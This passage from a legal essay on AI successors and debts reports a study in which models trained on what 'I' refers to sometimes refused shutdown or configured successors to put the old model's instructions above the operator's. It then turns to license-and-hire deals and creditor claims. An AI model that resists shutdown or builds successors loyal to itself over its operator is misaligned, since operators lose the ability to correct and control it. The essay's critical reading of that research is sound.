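| What "I" refers to | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts shutdown if an identical copy takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated model takes over | Trains its successor as its own continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
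| No special training | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 4 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 11 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 48 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 44 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 43 |
| Running process | 0 | 11 | 5 | 10 |

In the successor test, the model could train its successor as its own continuation, as a separate individual that put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as one that followed the operator. The original models chose the last option 96 percent of the time. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose it only 41 to 46 percent of the time, and they chose the successor that put the old model's instructions first 8 to 17 percent of the time.

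In another test, the models could increase the share of one identity in the successor's training data. The trained versions favored their own identity in 67 to 88 percent of answers.

Hao and Ho overstate the result when they describe the choice of continuation as going "against the operator's instruction". The prompt said the operator had asked the model to develop its successor and that the model was deciding how to configure it. It did not tell the model to choose obedience to the operator. The result shows what these models preferred when they had discretion.

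Another test is also weaker evidence of self-continuation than it first appears. Models overwhelmingly gave the successor their own goals or preferences, but the original models did this too. When the researchers asked three of the model families to configure the successor of an unrelated system, the trained versions made nearly the same choices, so they may have just preferred to keep an existing setup.

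The researchers trained each version only once, and the models picked from fixed options without taking any real action. None of the scenarios involved a debt or a promise, so the study doesn't show that models would use successors to escape obligations. It does give a good reason not to decide who is bound by asking the model, because whether a copy regards itself as the one that made the promise can depend on a few hours' worth of training examples about the word "I".

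The models had to choose three of six things to carry over to a second deployment. Averaged across the five original models, 93 percent of answers included the current goals, 81 percent the tool connections and only 38 percent the conversation history and stored memories. The models had less reason to choose the memories because, according to the prompt, any replacement would include every fact needed for the work. But an open promise may exist only in the history and memories, so an operator shouldn't let the outgoing model decide whether to keep them.

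### Taking the staff and the technology

Large technology companies already use license-and-hire deals to separate a business from its legal entity without a merger or a full purchase. The large company hires an AI startup's best people and pays to license its technology, while the startup keeps its legal existence, contracts and debts. Daily Journal's *Tech giants sidestep antitrust scrutiny with 'reverse acquihires' to snag AI talent* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have all used this structure.

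Later deals followed the pattern of Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. Fridman (2026) recounts in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees moved to Microsoft, including two of its founders. Microsoft paid $620 million for a license and $30 million for an agreement not to sue. Inflection appointed new leaders and began selling its technology to businesses.

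The companies' main reason seems to be speed. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, explains that the structure avoids the notice and waiting period that American antitrust law requires for large acquisitions. She thinks the license fee also buys off investors, who might otherwise sue the founders and directors for abandoning them. When Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, people working on AI at Google reportedly didn't know what the company would do with the licensed technology.

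No claimant appears to have argued in court so far that the hiring company is the startup's successor and owes its debts, although such a claim could have been filed without attracting notice. The public argument has been about competition. Three senators told the antitrust agencies that these deals "function as de facto mergers", according to FastAIJobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map*. They meant that the deals should face merger review. A creditor arguing that a deal was a de facto merger would have to meet a different test.

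That creditor would probably lose under the traditional exceptions. The startup survives, which counts against both de facto merger and mere continuation. Its investors usually receive money rather than shares in the hiring company, which doesn't meet New York's requirement of continuous ownership. The founders' new jobs wouldn't count as continuous ownership even in Pennsylvania, where the court in *Campbell v. WeCare* held that a salary and cash were not enough. A payment of $650 million also makes it hard to call the sale a fraud on creditors. But if the startup passed that money to its investors while it still owed large debts, creditors could try to recover it from the investors.

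Fridman wants regulators to treat these deals as purchases of the startup's assets, specifically its know-how and business information. Her argument is persuasive for antitrust law, but winning it wouldn't help creditors much, because a company that buys assets normally doesn't take on the seller's debts. One factor she suggests is whether the large company takes over the startup's earlier mission. That is close to Michigan's continuity-of-enterprise test, which covers product injuries and, since *Foster*, generally applies only when the old company can't pay.

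Outcomes for the startup vary. AIwire (2025) reported that Cognition took on the remaining team at Windsurf, an AI coding company, after Windsurf lost its leaders in a deal of this kind. A customer of such a company may have to find out which of the two businesses now holds its contract and which holds its data.

Suppose a startup has promised a hospital never to train its models on patients' conversations. A large company then licenses the model, receives the conversations with it and hires everyone who knew about the promise. In a merger, the promise would have passed to the large company by statute. Under the license, the startup is still bound by the promise but no longer controls what the large company does with its copies of the model and conversations. Privacy law may protect the patients anyway. The hospital's safest course is to make the startup agree in advance not to hand over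 the model or the data until the recipient has made the same promise directly to the hospital.
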